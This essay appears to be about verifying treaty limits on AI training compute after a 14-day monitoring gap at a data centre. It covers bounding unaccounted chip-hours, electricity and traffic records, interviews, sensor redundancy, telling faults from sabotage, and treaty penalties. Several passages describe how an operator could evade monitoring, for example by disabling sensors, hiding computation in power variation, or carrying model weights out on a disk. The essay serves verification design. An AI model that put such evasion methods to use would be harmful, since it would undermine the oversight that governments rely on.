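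Inspectors can lower the bound by subtracting declared work that they can verify. The site had 3.36 million chip-hours available. Suppose it had permission for a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes 556,000 chip-hours, and the developer had committed to the code, data and settings before 1 March. Inspectors can subtract the run if the checkpoints survive and sample segments match when repeated. If they can also confirm 2.15 million chip-hours of inference from stored requests and answers, about 654,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for, enough for 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

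Records from the gap are weaker evidence than ordinary records because the verifier received no hashes at the time. A hash handed over after the gap shows only that nobody has altered the file since the handover. But to fabricate inference records for the gap, an operator would need outputs that match when the verifier reruns the model, and generating them takes roughly as much computation as serving real customers. Such records therefore serve as proof of work, provided the operator did not produce them on other chips, at another time or with a computational shortcut.

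*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that checks on inference substantially slow hidden training. They are a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95 per cent of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, and repeat runs strict enough to cut hidden messages below 0.01 per cent of capacity. The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels. Even if a proof accounted for 95 per cent of computation at the example site, the remaining 5 per cent would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a quarter of the cap but more than twice the limit on further training.

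More work can strengthen every claim except the one about copies. Inspectors can still say that no copy left before 1 March, if their earlier records support it. They can also start a new baseline for a model created after the gap.

### Traces of past computation

Electricity records could lower the bound most. The power company's meter may keep running when the verifier's instruments fail. If it shows that the chips were idle for all but 60 hours, then at the speed assumed here they had too little time for a run at the cap.

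A low power reading does not rule out all undeclared computation, however. The variation in overhead power that Kimpson and colleagues measured on A100s could hide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the example site, though only if the chips ran the lowest-energy operations, which produce nothing useful. If the chips were busy with declared work, power readings alone would rule out almost no undeclared computation. Even the team's tightest limit, which requires re-running the declared work, would allow 3 × 10^23 FLOP of useful capacity over these 14 days, or 7 × 10^23 of theoretical peak.

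All these figures depend on meter readings that nobody can forge, and the power company may answer to the government under inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

Telephone and internet companies might have logs of the traffic that left the site. Equipment to record all of it exists. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to tap, time-stamp and record the network of its Frankfurt exchange. But full recordings take up so much space that companies soon delete them. Until May 2026, the strictest tier of an American rule for government agencies required them to keep such recordings for only 72 hours. Daily totals take up almost no space, and a low total could show that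 nobody sent a terabyte out by cable, though someone could still have carried the data out on a disk.

Finding a forbidden checkpoint on the site's disks would prove a violation, but finding none would prove little, because the operator had two weeks to erase or remove anything. Customers' records are more useful because the operator does not hold them. Baker and colleagues suggest that, for privacy, large customers keep their own logs and submit them on request. After a gap, these logs could also help confirm how much inference the operator did.

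Using hardware wear to infer what chips did during a gap is speculative. Chips have no known equivalent of the graphite that records a reactor's output, and Baker and colleagues mention wear only as a factor in how much energy a chip uses per operation. Chips do age with heat and use, but two weeks would add little to years of wear, and nothing suggests that training wears a chip differently from inference.

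Interviews need no new technology. A hidden run would involve researchers, managers and the people who run the cluster, and Baker and colleagues list what each group would probably know. They propose that staff regularly visit a building secured by the verifier. All visits would be the same length so that the operator could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the operator's declarations against what they remember, which might expose a false statement even if they knew of no violation. But under the draft treaty, a researcher's home government may oversee interviews about banned research, which would discourage frank answers. Interviews helped in South Africa because the government wanted its past understood. A state could defeat interviews by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them little.

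Researchers have tested two of these methods, power measurement and repeat runs, on AI chips, and companies already sell traffic recorders. But no one appears to have published a trial that uses any of these methods to reconstruct what happened during a monitoring gap at a data centre.

### Making a gap less costly

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. The designers of such a system therefore still have time to plan for its failures.

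The cheapest precaution is for the monitoring device to keep recording when it loses its connection to the verifier, so that inspectors get the evidence late instead of losing it. In Iran, the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and never had to release them. Cankaya's *A system overview* addresses this problem by treating a missing record as a failed check. To keep recording through a gap, the device would also need its own battery and tamper-evident storage for the hashes it could not send.

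Storing 14 days of readings from the whole site would cost about $220,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the chips. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, which at two bytes each comes to 483 gigabytes per chip over that period, or 4.8 million gigabytes for the site. Baker and colleagues cite a disk price of $90 for 2 terabytes. The detector uses only 25 numbers for every five seconds, which would take up about 240 gigabytes for the whole site. But inspectors who kept only these numbers could not apply better methods to the original readings later. Cankaya considers the option of later analysis valuable because a cheater would have to guess what future software might find.

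The greater burden on the operator is the loss of secrecy. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting users' data after a few days if inspectors find no discrepancy. A 14-day gap would outlast that period, so the operator would have to stop deleting data whenever monitoring failed, and customers would have to accept the longer retention.

Overlapping sensors help if they fail for different reasons and support the same claim. When a network tap fails, power meter readings can still put an upper bound on how much the chips computed, but they can't show whether a file left. Each important claim therefore needs its own backup. Cankaya notes that an attacker would have to disable the verifier's devices, and perhaps a third party's, and also make them send plausible data, since the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. The drawback is that the operator must accept more equipment from foreign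 suppliers inside its building, and every device is another way information could leak.

Dividing the site into smaller balance areas limits how much computation a single monitoring failure can hide. If the 10,000 chips were split evenly among ten separately monitored halls and one hall lost monitoring for 14 days, the bound would fall to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the cap. To stay below the limit on further training as well, a hall could hold no more than about 200 chips. Slow links between halls make the site less useful to an operator who wants to move large jobs between them, but the division helps only if the links remain slow during the gap. It also doesn't help if a power cut stops monitoring in all ten halls.

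The most drastic choice is to switch the chips off, as the draft treaty requires when monitoring falls short. It is easier to maintain knowledge that chips are off than knowledge of what they are computing. An inspector could open the main circuit breaker and seal it, and the seal would need no electricity. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use, shutting down 10,000 chips would cost the operator $480,000 a day. Hospitals and companies that depend on the site would lose its services, and anyone able to break a sensor could trigger the shutdown.

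If the parties set a maximum tolerated gap for each site in advance, a minor fault such as a loose cable need not cause a shutdown. The example site would need a gap of 69 hours to complete a training run at the cap, according to the formula for the length of a run, but only 7 hours to complete forbidden further training. Allowing for faster software would cut both figures by more than half. The limit must also apply to the total length of all gaps, because an operator can save a checkpoint in one gap and resume training in the next. Two 40-hour gaps, for example, would be enough for the 69-hour run.

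An operator could use any amount the parties tolerate, so setting that amount is partly a political decision. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, rather than seismological findings. They did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

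### Fault, sabotage or cheating

A dead sensor looks much the same whether a component failed, an outsider attacked it or the operator disabled it. Failures of other devices can help inspectors tell which happened. If the same model has failed at a dozen other sites, a fault is more likely. If three unrelated devices stopped within a minute of one another, inspectors should look for a common cause, such as a power cut, and become suspicious if they find none.

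The parties also need a rule for cases that remain unclear. They could presume that the operator made the worst use of the gap, or wait for evidence that it did. Suppose 200 declared sites each have one serious gap a year, and operators caused two of those gaps to cheat. If the parties presume guilt, they make 198 false accusations a year. If they wait for proof, and investigators find it in a quarter of the real cases, they miss an average of 1.5 of the two real cases each year.

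Each rule also changes how operators behave. Presuming guilt after a gap gives them a strong reason to maintain the sensors. But it also lets a terrorist group or a rival government bring sanctions on an innocent country by cutting a cable. And an operator who expects to be treated as a cheat loses little by cheating once the monitors stop working. If the parties instead wait for proof, the easiest way to cheat is to break the sensors.

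The verifier would do better to presume the worst when calculating the bound but not when assigning blame. Whoever caused the failure, it would assume that the chips had spent all their unexplained time on forbidden training, and adjust its claims and future checks to match. Penalties would require evidence of intent. This separation is an inference from nuclear practice, where the IAEA counts a failure to meet its objectives as a possible anomaly regardless of the reason. Honest operators would still carry a burden. The unexplained total never expires, because a hidden checkpoint stays usable, and at a very large site small accounting errors would soon push the total past the cap.

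A verifier can judge an operator's conduct after a gap more easily than the cause of the gap. An operator may be unable to prevent a power cut, but it can let inspectors in, preserve the records and allow staff to talk. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal a violation in itself.

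Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a normal rate of faults and investigate when it is exceeded. The limit must also apply to the verifier, whose own device could be built to fail deliberately and leak one bit of secret information each time. Suppose honest sites have two random outages a year on average. A given site would have six or more in only 1.7 per cent of years, but among 200 sites, three or four would do so in an average year. Exceeding the limit is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The investigation is meant to determine whether the cause was technical error or malice, but that finding would not identify which side was responsible for any malice.

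### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues arrange the possible responses by severity. The verifier would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those in nuclear arms control. Next it could investigate the suspicious part of the site more intensively by repeating more of the declared work and interviewing more people. The extra burden would give operators another reason to avoid unexplained faults.

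If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to more intrusive checks. Tests that normally reveal only a pass or a fail might reveal more, although even a few kilobytes could expose an algorithm. The operator's staff, and eventually the verifier's, might read the code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that some or all of the operator's chips stay off during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, so that a state cannot combine several ambiguous violations into a serious one.

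Under the draft treaty, a party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must then grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials of another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Scher and colleagues adapted the clarification deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long.

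They are probably right. With five days for an explanation and one for access, the process would take six days even if the Council decided at once. In that time, the 10,000 chips could complete two runs at the cap, so they would have to be off while the parties talk. Inspectors should already have access to declared sites, so challenge inspections would matter mainly for following evidence to other places. The draft limits them to 20 a year in each country, which might be enough to check suspected data centres but not to search for a copied disk.

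The United States and China could also each veto a challenge inspection. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically. It argues that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron. Automatic triggers would need no vote or accusation, and they suit monitoring gaps particularly well because a gap's length is easy to establish. At the example site, the chips might switch off after seven hours without monitoring, inspectors might enter within a day, and a review of every claim about the site might begin after 69 hours.

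For a proven violation, the Council could require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes and are a last resort under the draft. Any party may also take them on "credible evidence" of forbidden work, but the draft does not define "credible evidence". A party could therefore use a broken sensor as a pretext for an attack, unless negotiators state that an unexplained gap in monitoring does not count as such evidence.

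### Wording the conclusion

After the investigation, the verifier has to tell governments what it still knows. A useful statement gives the dates it covers, the evidence behind it and the assumptions in any calculation. "We found no evidence of a violation" is not enough, because it would be true of the example site even if nobody had looked. Iran's remark that inspectors had never reported the diversion of a single gram has a similar weakness.

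A full claim could be "On 17 March, inspectors identified all 10,000 registered chips at the site by their cryptographic keys." Because the claim covers only one fact on one day, the monitoring gap does not weaken it.

A bounded claim could be: "Inspectors cannot account for 654,000 chip-hours between 1 and 15 March. At 40 per cent utilisation, this is enough for 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP." The verifier should add that this amount is slightly below the cap but about nine times the limit on further training. It should also give the utilisation at which the result would change, which here is 43 per cent. At that level, the same chip-hours would be enough for a run at the cap, so a headline finding that the site stayed below the cap would depend on an unmeasured difference of three percentage points in utilisation.

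A verifier could withdraw a claim by stating, "We no longer state that this model's weights exist only at the declared site. Our last evidence for that dates from 1 March, and no later inspection can replace it." Withdrawing the claim is not an accusation. It lets other governments know that they should plan as if a copy might exist, instead of relying on knowledge that the verifier no longer has.
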